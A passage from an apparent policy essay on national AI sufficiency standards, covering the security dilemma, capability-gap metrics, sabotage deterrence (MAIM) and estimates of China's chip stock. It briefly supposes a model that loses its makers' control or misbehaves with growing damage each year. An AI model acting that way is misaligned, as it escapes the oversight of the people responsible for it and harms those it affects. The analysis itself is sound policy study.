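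Naval defeat would also have endangered Britain more than Germany. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thought Grey was only partly right, because the Royal Navy could still threaten Germany's colonies and trade, as the Germans knew. Equal fleets would therefore not have made Britain and Germany equally safe, so even a ratio that both governments accepted might not have given both enough security.

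Jervis argued that two things determine whether the dilemma is severe or mild in a given period. One is whether other governments can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If they can, a country can make itself safer without alarming anyone. The other is whether attack or defence has the advantage. To judge this, he proposed asking whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its enemy spends on offensive forces. This ratio is c in the crude model above.

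The ratio of the cost of defence to the cost of attack also determines whether an arms race ends. Suppose that defence costs half as much as attack and one country adds 100 units of forces. Its rival can restore its safety with 50, the first country then needs 25, and the additions keep shrinking towards a combined total of 200. If defence costs one and a half times as much as attack, the additions grow from 100 to 150 to 225 and so on without end. Jervis did not use these figures, but he described the first pattern as leading to a stable equilibrium. He added that where defence is much stronger than attack, each side can be content with forces far smaller than the other's.

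He separated this from the question of whether a country would do better to strike first or wait, given the forces it already has. A country can have a favourable spending ratio and still be tempted to attack in a crisis, if striking first would destroy weapons it would otherwise have to face. Nixon's second criterion for a sufficient nuclear force was that the Soviet Union should have no incentive to strike first.

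Offensive and defensive AI capabilities are hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in software helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them, and the chips that run it look the same either way. A country might therefore buy a great deal of AI capacity for purely defensive reasons and still give its rival good reason to worry. It is harder to say whether AI gives the advantage to attackers or defenders.

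Jervis also showed why a country that can survive an attack needs less to be secure. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait until an aggressor had made its intentions clear, because it was an island with stable politics. Austria had strong neighbours on every side and feared that revolution would spread to its own subjects, so it claimed the right to interfere in smaller states' affairs. If it had waited until a threat was unmistakable, it might have been too late to resist. For AI, this suggests that backup systems, spare electrical transformers and hospitals that can work on paper for a week can replace some capability. A government whose services would survive a successful attack need not treat each new foreign model as an emergency.

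However, ministers may misjudge how vulnerable their country is. Bismarck's wars had been short and decisive, with low losses, and European leaders concluded that the next war would also reward whoever attacked first. Trenches and machine guns proved them wrong in 1914, with enormous losses. In the crude model, they had guessed the wrong value of c. A government could make the same mistake by overestimating or underestimating the power of AI-enabled attack.

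Jervis observed that when states define security broadly, their efforts to protect it will almost surely clash. He quoted a French spokesman who said in 1930 that security covered the world's respect for a nation and its economic interests, as well as its territory. This is a practical argument for a security-only standard, since two countries can both be free from attack but cannot both lead the world. Promises to allies cause a milder version of the same problem. After the First World War, France could protect its friends in eastern Europe only by being able to invade Germany, and the Germans had no guarantee that France would invade only to defend them.

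All of this assumes that the rival also wants safety, which may not be true. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) distinguishes a "greedy" state from an insecure one. The standard prescription against a greedy state is deterrence, which he says would mean, for China and Russia, strengthening American military advantages, communicating resolve and weakening both countries economically and politically. An insecure rival is harder to deal with, because the same measures may frighten it into arming further. A rule that requires a clear lead therefore makes most sense against a greedy rival. A rule that requires the ability to withstand attack works against either kind, because it denies a greedy state its gains and threatens an insecure one less, provided that the rival can recognise the defences as defensive.

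Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, applied Jervis's reasoning to a race for superintelligence. They accepted racing advocates' assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states act mainly to survive. They argued that, on those assumptions, a race would be dangerous even for the leader, because rivals might attack the project, its makers might lose control of the superintelligence, and the few people who ran the project could dominate their own country.

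They described the result as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to race. In their illustration, each country receives 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it receives 2 and the other receives nothing. With these payoffs, a country does better by holding back if it thinks the chance of its rival holding back is above one in nine.

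That threshold depends on valuing mutual restraint at 10 points. If mutual restraint were worth only 2.5 points, a country would have to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival would also hold back. Katzke and Futerman also gave an example in which racing is the rational choice. An American government believes that developing superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control, and that if it holds back there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it instead. A government that thinks only of national survival will then go ahead, despite the 10 per cent risk of disaster. Katzke and Futerman therefore put their hopes in verification, which would lower the 20 per cent chance that China builds it.

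### Gaps that close and gaps that do not

Relative standards also depend on how a gap changes over time. If a rival's lead will disappear, a country may only need to stay safe until then. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) works out when a lead disappears, and finds that two measures of the same models can give opposite answers.

A developer with a fixed budget and a leading developer that spends more each year both benefit as chips become cheaper and algorithms improve. Fogelson and colleagues estimated that each year chips deliver about 1.36 times as much computing per dollar, better algorithms make that computing about 2.8 times as effective, and the leading developers roughly triple their spending. At those rates, effective compute, which is compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms, grows about 3.8-fold a year for the fixed-budget developer and 11.4-fold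 for the leader. If they start level, the leader has about 243 times as much effective compute after five years.

A measure counts as "meek" if the difference between the two developers' scores on it shrinks toward zero, however large the difference in compute becomes. The name comes from the idea that meek models will inherit the earth. In symbols, let C₀ be the effective compute with which both start, let a and b be the yearly growth factors of the slower and faster developer, and let P(C) be the score that a model with effective compute C achieves. The measure is meek if, for every b > a > 1 and every C₀ > 0,

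P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as the number of years t → ∞.

They call every other measure "mighty", whether the gap grows forever or settles at a constant size. They assume only that the score changes smoothly with compute and that more compute never lowers it.

Every bounded measure is meek. A bounded measure is a score with a ceiling, such as the percentage of test questions answered correctly. Both developers' scores keep rising or stay level, and neither can pass the ceiling, so both must settle toward the highest value that the measure can approach. The gap between them therefore tends to zero. The leader gets close to that value earlier but cannot pass it. This result applies to tests on any subject, including chemistry questions and hacking exercises.

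Unbounded measures have no ceiling, and on most of them the leader stays ahead. For the gap to close, the score must grow more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. In symbols,

P(C) / log log C → 0 as C → ∞.

This rule requires, as a technical condition, that the score's rate of growth relative to log log C eventually move in only one direction.

Log log C grows extraordinarily slowly. With natural logarithms it is about 4.0 when C is 10^24, and squaring the compute to 10^48 raises it only to about 4.7. It marks the boundary because of what two logarithms do to exponential growth:

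1. The developers' compute at time t is b^t × C₀ and a^t × C₀, and the ratio between these amounts grows without limit.
2. One logarithm turns the amounts into t × log b + log C₀ and t × log a + log C₀. The difference between them still grows every year, but their ratio approaches log b / log a.
3. A second logarithm turns that ratio into a difference, so the gap settles at log(log b / log a).

With the growth rates above, the gap on log log C would settle at about 0.60, while the gap on a score that rose with log C would widen by about 1.1 every year. Fogelson and colleagues also proved that a measure is meek under exponential growth in compute exactly when it is meek under slower, power-law growth over time. The result would therefore still hold if spending slowed, although convergence would take longer.

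Many bounded measures have unbounded counterparts. A chess program cannot win more than 100 per cent of its games against a human champion, and on that measure a cheap smartphone has caught up with the best computers. But chess programs can still get stronger relative to one another. Similarly, as a test score approaches 100 per cent, the error rate can keep falling, from one in a hundred to one in a thousand and beyond. By a widely used formula for how models improve with scale, halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. A country that needs ever greater reliability will see the leader pull away on a task where a user satisfied with 95 per cent sees no difference.

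The time horizon is the best-known unbounded measure of AI. METR, the research organisation that devised it, tests models on tasks for which it knows how long skilled people usually take. It then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of four hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours.

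Fogelson and colleagues drew on earlier theoretical work to explain why horizons can rise so quickly. Suppose that a task consists of many independent steps and that a model fails each step with probability ε. The number of steps it can complete with an overall success rate q is

n = log q / log(1 − ε), or roughly −log q / ε when ε is small.

A model that fails 1 per cent of steps can complete about 69 steps with an even chance of success, while one that fails half a per cent can complete about 138. From there, the error rate can fall by only another half a percentage point, but the number of steps the model can complete still doubles each time the rate halves.

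### An illustration with two countries

Suppose that country A's best model has a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours and country B's has one of 4 hours. Suppose also that a model's chance of success is given by a simple formula:

success = 1 / (1 + task length / horizon).

These countries and numbers are invented. The formula is close to METR's fitted curves but slightly steeper, because its 50 per cent horizon is four times its 80 per cent horizon, while Fogelson and colleagues report a ratio of five.

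On a 15-minute task, country A's model succeeds about 98 per cent of the time and country B's about 94 per cent, so an official who tested short tasks would report near-parity. On a 16-hour task, they succeed 50 and 20 per cent of the time, so one who tested long tasks would report a large lead for country A. Country A's horizon is four times as long as country B's whichever task is tested. If horizons double every four months, country B is two doublings, or eight months, behind. If they doubled every seven months, the figure that Fogelson and colleagues took from METR's earlier work, it would be fourteen months behind.

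The score gap on a fixed test also changes even when the lag stays the same. The table shows both countries' scores on a 16-hour task, rounded to whole numbers, with a horizon that doubles every four months.

| Date | A's success (%) | B's success (%) | Gap (points) | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months ago | 6 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 months ago | 20 | 6 | 14 | 8 |
| Now | 50 | 20 | 30 | 8 |
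| In 4 months | 67 | 33 | 33 | 8 |
| In 16 months | 94 | 80 | 14 | 8 |
| In 24 months | 98 | 94 | 4 | 8 |

An adviser in country B who watched only the gap in scores would have raised the alarm over the past 16 months and would relax over the next 24, although B stays eight months behind throughout.

The gap in test scores can shrink while the lag in years grows. In the model with one fixed and one growing budget, the fixed-budget developer advances at about 55 per cent of the leader's speed. It needs about nine years to reach what the leader achieved in five, and about eighteen to reach what the leader achieved in ten, so its lag grows from four years to eight. Yet its gap on any test with a maximum score eventually disappears. A country in this position would conclude that it was failing if it had set its standard as a lag, and that it had nearly succeeded if it had set it as a test score.

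Whether the absolute or the relative level matters more depends on what the capability is for. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that some dangers arrive almost completely once a model passes a threshold, such as helping a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. A leading country's advantage does little to protect it from these dangers in the long run, because many others will cross the same threshold. They argue that limiting a rival's chips only delays the rival in such cases, as long as its hardware and algorithms keep improving at a steady rate. A lead can last where the danger has no ceiling, as with the number of targets an attacker can reach or the speed of an attack.

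They give a related example in which an AI model misbehaves half as often each year, but each incident does three times as much damage as the year before because the model is more capable. The expected harm rises by half every year, even as the model's score on a test of behaviour improves. Harm from cyberattacks could rise in the same way if fewer succeeded but those that did grew more destructive.

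### What the convergence result leaves out

Two of the limits Fogelson and colleagues set on their argument matter a great deal for national security. Their framework cannot represent positional contests, in which the reward goes to whoever is ahead. If a buyer gives a contract to the best model, the leader wins even when the runner-up scores only slightly lower. War and hacking are partly positional. An intruder's success depends on the defender's skill as well as the intruder's own, so no function of one country's compute can describe it. They also note that a model good at finding flaws may help attackers and a different one good at repairing them may help defenders, so knowing that both skills spread is not enough to tell who benefits.

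The other limit is that the theorem does not show how long a gap will stay open. A gap that eventually closes usually widens first, as in the table. Knowing that a rival's advantage will eventually vanish is little use to a government that could suffer an attack in the next two years.

The result also assumes that improvements in chips and algorithms reach everyone. If leading companies keep their methods secret, the followers improve more slowly, though Fogelson and colleagues argue that they still converge on bounded measures unless shared progress stops altogether. Under the dominance doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues describe it, a country with superintelligence might stop that progress by using threats or force to shut down every other AI programme. The theorem doesn't cover a rival whose compute no longer grows, so it cannot refute the doctrine. It shows only that the doctrine depends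 on more than a lead in spending.

### Being able to disable a rival's project

A government that fears such an outcome could try to stop the leader before it wins. This is the main proposal of *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, and the expectation of sabotage discourages states from making such a bid.

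The threat can escalate in stages. A state could begin by spying on a project, then covertly interfere with it, then openly attack its computers or power supply, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want the superpowers to remain exposed to one another in this way. They compare this to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other's retaliation.

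As a sufficiency standard, this is an outcome test. A country has enough capability if it can stop any rival's bid for dominance. This is much less demanding than leadership. A country would need good enough intelligence to notice a dangerous project and the means to disable it, but not the best model or the most chips. Two rivals can both meet the test, just as the United States and the Soviet Union could both retaliate against a nuclear attack. A small country without long-range weapons or strong cyber forces may still be unable to meet it.

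The standard also limits defence, because if two countries can each disable the other's leading AI project, neither project is safe from sabotage. In theory, a government could protect its hospitals and water supply while leaving its largest data centres exposed. But data centres draw electricity from grids that also serve hospitals, so an attack on a project's power supply could harm the people the standard is supposed to protect.

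Katzke and Futerman partly support the premise. They argue that a state might accept the risks of a limited attack to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. In their view, a race could avoid this danger only if the rival did not understand what was at stake, if the project stayed secret, or if the rival thought it had a good chance of winning. But they present the prospect of attack as a reason to avoid a race, because a limited attack between nuclear powers may not stay limited. The incentive to attack, which is supposed to deter a project, could start a war if deterrence failed.

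Critics doubt that the threat would work as nuclear threats do. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* argues that the comparison fails because it is unclear which act would cross the line, outsiders can see little of a rival's progress, and a victim may not know who attacked it or be able to retaliate. Nuclear powers had fewer of these problems, since a missile launch is unmistakable. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal's designers admit. If that is right, a government could attack a harmless project by mistake or notice a dangerous one too late.

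The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risk of losing control of superintelligence, accepts the basic picture but not the remedy. Its paper *Refining MAIM* argues that the red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor, and that sabotage may not deny a rival much progress. Some arithmetic supports the second criticism. If horizons double every four months, an attack that delays a project by six months leaves its horizon at about 35 per cent of what it would have been. The project then starts advancing again, and the attacker has to strike again. An attack that also destroyed the chip supply would set the project back further, but it would look much more like the start of a war.

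*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defense of the proposal in AI Frontiers, replies that states will want to threaten sabotage whatever its faults, because a country that held superintelligence alone might gain the overwhelming power that the dominance doctrine predicts. This is a persuasive account of states' motives, but it leaves open whether sabotage would succeed. A government that is unsure whether its attack would stop a rival cannot know that it has enough AI capability.

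## Inventories of chips and computing power

Chips are the easiest part of a rival country's AI capability to count. A handful of companies design most advanced AI chips, makers publish the speed of most chip models, and satellites can photograph the power supply and cooling towers that tens of thousands of chips in one place need. Compute is therefore the closest AI equivalent to the warship tonnage and missile launchers counted in earlier arms agreements. Even so, within a year and a half, the research group Epoch AI published figures of 15 per cent, just over 5 per cent and about 10 per cent for China's share of the world's compute.

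### From operations per second to a national total

A chip's speed is the number of arithmetic operations it can perform each second, and it depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. The H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second on numbers stored in 16 bits, and about twice as many on numbers stored in 8. To compare chips, Epoch AI divides each chip's highest 8-bit speed by the H100's and expresses the result in H100-equivalents. Huawei's Ascend 910C is worth about 0.76 H100-equivalents, and Nvidia's newer B200 about 2.5.

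An estimate of a country's computing power can double or halve depending on the numerical precision assumed. In a comment on *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, a reader cited a speech on a Chinese government website that put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops (a petaflop is 10^15 operations per second) at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100 chips if officials counted 16-bit operations, or about 800,000 if they counted 8-bit ones.

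Nobody has a list of every chip, so analysts work from other records. They estimate sales from companies' earnings reports and disclosures, press coverage and industry analysts' estimates, as in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. They then divide those sales among buyers to estimate who owns the chips. They use customs records to trace where the chips went, but the usual codes cover far more than AI chips. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*, from the trade-data service OEC, follows a code for processors in general. World imports under that code fell 15 per cent in 2023 as companies ran down stocks left over from the pandemic, even though demand for AI chips was rising sharply.

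Computing power can also be estimated from electricity capacity. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The method works less well for planned data centres. Sesterce, a company planning data centres in France, announced 500,000 chips for 600 megawatts. These figures were inconsistent, so Epoch AI relied on the power figure and recorded 300,000 chips.

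### Three figures for China's share

The 15 per cent figure dates from May 2025 and comes from Epoch AI, which added up the performance of the known GPU clusters, or large groups of linked AI chips, in each country. The United States had about three-quarters of the total. These shares cover only clusters that researchers had found, and researchers probably miss more in some countries than in others. The Federal Reserve (2026), using the same data, told readers to treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because China's computing infrastructure is so opaque.

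The lowest figure for China's share, just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). It assigns chips to the companies that bought them and leaves out smuggled chips, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and those made by smaller Chinese chipmakers. China's share had also been falling because American cloud companies were buying chips so quickly.

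According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, published in October 2026, 72 per cent of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. These customs-based figures count each chip in the country where it arrives, whoever owns it.

Smuggling alone could account for most of the difference between a 5 and a 10 per cent Chinese share of the world's AI chips. By the end of 2025, Chinese companies had acquired roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal purchases or domestic production. Epoch AI's median estimate is that another 660,000 were smuggled. Together these make almost 1.9 million, about 9 per cent of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide.

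ChinaTalk went further and added the chips that Chinese companies use remotely.

| Source of China's compute | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
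| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14 per cent of world sales. A colleague at ChinaTalk independently reached nearly the same number by estimating how much compute China would need to train and run its models. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk claimed confidence only to within an order of magnitude. A later, higher estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the compute China can access at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian trade report. Part of the increase is real growth, because the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025.

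### Smuggled and rented chips

Traders have evaded the American export controls of October 2022 for most of the time since they took effect. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled by the end of 2025 (90 per cent range). Epoch AI made the estimate from both ends of the trade, beginning with indictments and press investigations about chips that had gone missing outside China. These cases added up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them accounted for nearly nine-tenths of that total. In the larger one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, an allegation that no court has yet confirmed.

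The researchers then had to guess how much smuggling goes undetected. They assumed that investigators catch between 10 and 80 per cent, with a median of 25 per cent based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. They also made a second estimate by multiplying the number of vendors selling banned chips inside China by the number each might sell. The estimate based on missing chips had a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the one based on vendors about 700,000, which they combined into 660,000. At the top of the range, most of China's computing power would be smuggled. A single news story can also change such estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro case became public.

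Customs data can reveal some of this trade because the exporting and importing countries should both record each shipment. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

American rules generally allow a Chinese company to rent advanced Nvidia chips in another country and use them over the internet, unless the customer or purpose is on a restricted list. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has access to a large cluster that the American company Oracle runs in Johor, Malaysia. A chip in that cluster counts as Malaysian in a customs tally, American in an ownership tally and Chinese in a tally of users. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves companies based in China, and none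 would say.

It is unclear whether a government should count rented chips toward its own security. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese laboratories can use them for large training runs because of the delay in sending data over long distances, although a reader replied that Chinese limits on exporting data are probably the bigger obstacle. More importantly, the chip owner's government can end the rental. The Institute for Progress forecasts that Chinese companies will rent the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s by the end of 2027, up from 1 million in 2026, and that American-designed chips will provide about 65 per cent of all the compute China can reach. In a serious crisis with the United States, China could lose much of this compute within days. Smuggled chips would keep working, though Nvidia would not repair them.

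### Counting chips from orbit

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is the best public test of what outsiders can learn about a site that they cannot enter. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, worked from commercial satellite images in several steps:

1. They looked for cooling equipment. AI servers give off far more heat than ordinary ones, so they excluded a whole zone of the campus where the roofs had few cooling towers.
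2. They estimated how much heat the remaining cooling units could remove, and from that how much power the computers inside could draw. Four buildings came to 286 megawatts.
3. They looked for signs that each building was running. One image showed what appeared to be water vapour above a tower, and others showed coloured ghosts around the fans, which meant that the blades were turning. They judged that three of the four buildings were in use.
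4. They estimated which chips were inside from Huawei's sales records, assuming four months between sale and installation.

Researchers estimated that the Horinger site in China had about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 81,000 H100-equivalents in total. That is about 7 per cent of the compute at Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. Of the other Chinese sites the researchers examined, only two seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

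Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that the site's substation can supply 304 megawatts and its backup generators 230, which gives the power estimate some support. But the 90 per cent range for compute runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, nearly a factor of four. Satellite images can show roughly how much electricity a building uses, but not which chips use it. The analysts knew the owner was Huawei, which makes its own chips. If the owner had been a company that also bought smuggled Nvidia servers, they would have had to consider a much wider range of hardware.

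The images also show how quickly a count goes out of date. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a running log of the site, puts its compute at 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 and 81,000 in August 2026, and the analysts expect 141,000 by early 2028. Construction gives some warning of these increases, since a building of this kind takes about two years to go from its first walls to full operation.

### Equal stocks, unequal chips

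The H100-equivalent measures only how fast a chip can calculate, but a chip's usefulness also depends on its memory, its connections to other chips and its software. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with about 15 per cent of the arithmetic speed of the contemporary H200 to comply with export rules. The H20 still has plenty of memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk argues that it may be better than an H100 at running trained models. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which appear in the tables as only 224,000 H100-equivalents.

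In November 2026, Epoch AI published an index of how well chips run models that accounts for memory and communication between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for running AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year by that index, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A government that tracked only H100-equivalents would have underestimated how much AI work the world's chips could do.

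Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's depends heavily on whether it is measured in chips or computing power. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. But Nvidia's chips are much faster. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's output is about 880,000, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's roughly 23 million. The chip counts seem fairly reliable, at least for the recent past. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 in 2025, and SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, had projected 805,000.

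Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory (memory chips stacked next to the processor), and export controls limit what it can buy. Its leading chip of 2025 contained memory from Samsung or SK Hynix in South Korea and processors from TSMC in Taiwan. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign parts in 2026. If it then had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. A country that counted its Huawei chips as evidence of self-sufficiency would be relying on some parts it cannot replace.

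Actual performance is probably lower still, because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep training models on Western chips when they can get them. The gap is smaller for running models, where memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950DT, has half the H100's 8-bit speed but similar memory bandwidth, and it may offer as much bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's much faster B300.

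### Training models and running them

A country also uses its chips to train models and to run them. Training determines how good its best model is, and running models determines how many people, companies and soldiers can use it. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between the two in 2025, counting research as part of training, but gave research and training a larger share in 2024. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia. These would provide about 80,000 H100-equivalents, as much as Horinger has now. DeepSeek currently has no plans to train on them, so the installation would do little to improve China's best models but would make them much more widely available.

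Much of the world's compute is not used for frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Meta, for example, uses a large part of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. The size of the supply was also uncertain. Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents, but perhaps only 12 to 16 million were running, because installation takes months. OpenAI's share was about 9 per cent of the chips sold and between 11 and 15 per cent of those running.

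A government could order companies to move chips from advertising to defence in an emergency, much as Britain requisitioned merchant ships in wartime. Chips in commercial use may therefore deserve some weight in a security standard, but they would help only if the country also had capable models to run on them and engineers who could make the change quickly.

### How long a smaller stock takes to catch up

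Epoch AI researchers found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, according to EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware*, with a 95 per cent range of five to fourteen months. An eight-month halving time means a fall of nearly threefold a year, which matches the 2.8-fold gain that Fogelson and colleagues estimated. That rate makes it possible to calculate how long a country with fewer chips needs to match what the leader can do today. If the leader has R times as much compute, and the compute needed for a given result falls g-fold each year, a country whose stock stays constant needs

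t = log R / log g years.

According to the customs figures, the United States has 7.2 times as much compute as China (72 divided by 10). If g is 3, China would match today's American capability in about 1.8 years (log 7.2 / log 3) without adding any chips. If g is 6, it would take about 1.1 years. The calculation assumes that both countries devote the same share of their chips to training and that improvements in algorithms reach both.

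| American compute as a multiple of China's | Basis | Years to match at threefold a year | Years to match at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Known clusters, May 2025 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 7.2 | Customs records since 2022 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 16 | Training compute, Institute for Progress | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The largest ratio in the table is more than three times the smallest, but it lengthens the wait by only about 70 per cent, because the formula uses the logarithm of the ratio. The rate of algorithmic progress deserves at least as much debate as China's share, because at a ratio of 7.2 to 1 the wait is 14 months if the halving time is five months and 40 months if it is fourteen.

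A sixfold annual gain is just above the published range for algorithms alone, but it becomes realistic if China's stock of computing power also grows. The Institute for Progress forecasts that this stock will about double in 2027. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, the combined gain is sixfold, and China would reach today's American level in roughly 13 months.

Researchers measure a lag of only about six and a half months between the two countries' best models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* attributes much of the difference to drafting, a cycling term for saving effort by riding close behind the leader. Drafting includes distillation. Chinese laboratories can also skip dead ends because American companies have already shown which efficiency gains work. They buy the same specialised training data at a lower price and read what American researchers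 publish. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States in this way. The formula gives nearly the same lag for a doubling stock at 7.2 to 1, but this may be partly luck, since the Institute's ratio of 16 to 1 would give about 19 months.

American compute is also divided among rival companies. Each company trains its models on its own supply of chips, and none has close to 72 per cent of the world's supply. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, slightly less than all the compute inside China. OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers. A Chinese laboratory that concentrates its chips on one model therefore faces a competitor with less compute than the national ratio implies.

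Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in November that the lag of Chinese models might grow to as much as nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. To know how much capability it could count on in a crisis, the Chinese government would have to determine which part of its progress depends on continued access to American models to copy.

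### Targets and caps set in compute

Some governments have nevertheless set levels in compute. In January 2025 the British government accepted a recommendation in its AI Opportunities Action Plan to expand the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers for researchers and small companies, at least twentyfold by 2030. A roadmap published that July set the goal at 420 "AI exaflops", up from 21. A machine in Bristol with 5,448 chips, each about as powerful as an H100, supplies the existing 21, so the goal would take about 109,000 such chips. Dividing 420 exaflops (an exaflop is 10^18 operations per second) by the H100's 8-bit speed gives 210,000 chips, about twice as many, because the official figure uses a higher top speed that Nvidia quotes for calculations in which many of the numbers are zero.

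The goal is quickly becoming outdated under any conversion. The compute that chipmakers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's stock grew at that rate for five years, it would be almost 100 times as large, and a country that had expanded twentyfold would have about a fifth of its original share. Whether the smaller share matters depends on the goal's purpose. The Action Plan presents the goal as research capacity, and a researcher who can train a useful medical model on the Bristol machine can still do so if Texas has a larger one. The goal would make little sense as a level of protection, because the government did not derive it from any attack that Britain might face.

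In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have let most countries each import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027, with more available under special arrangements. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May, before the limits took effect. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 alone is more than 400 times one country's allowance.

A country could instead base its standard on the computing power that a specific job requires. Suppose it needs 90,000 H100-equivalents to search its hospitals, banks and power stations for software flaws. If the compute needed for the same work falls by two-thirds each year, the country would need 30,000 next year and 10,000 the year after. The requirement would rise again if attackers improved, but the country could recalculate it from the work itself, without knowing how many chips its rival had bought.

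Treaty proposals set upper limits on compute. In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published a draft agreement to prevent anyone from building superintelligence prematurely. It would forbid training runs of more than 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 needed in 2023 by common estimates. It would also require monitoring of runs above 10^22 operations and move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities that inspectors could watch.

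Inspectors could check the location of chips more easily than the size of training runs. The Horinger study suggests that satellites would reveal most large sites, and inspectors inside a building could count its chips and read their labels. Undeclared chips would be a harder problem. Epoch AI's median estimate of the compute smuggled into China equals about eight sites the size of Horinger, so even with honest American records, a treaty's initial inventory could be wrong by that much. Owners might also divide their chips into groups of 15 to stay below a treaty's threshold, as navies once built cruisers just below the Washington treaty's limit.

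Counting chips would not verify the cap on training. At full theoretical speed, Horinger could perform 10^24 operations in about three and a half hours, and at a third of that speed it would need less than 12 hours. A site allowed to run existing models could hide a forbidden training run within one night of normal use. Inspectors would need to see what the chips were doing, through logs or devices attached to the hardware, and owners would resist that because the same records could reveal commercial or military secrets.

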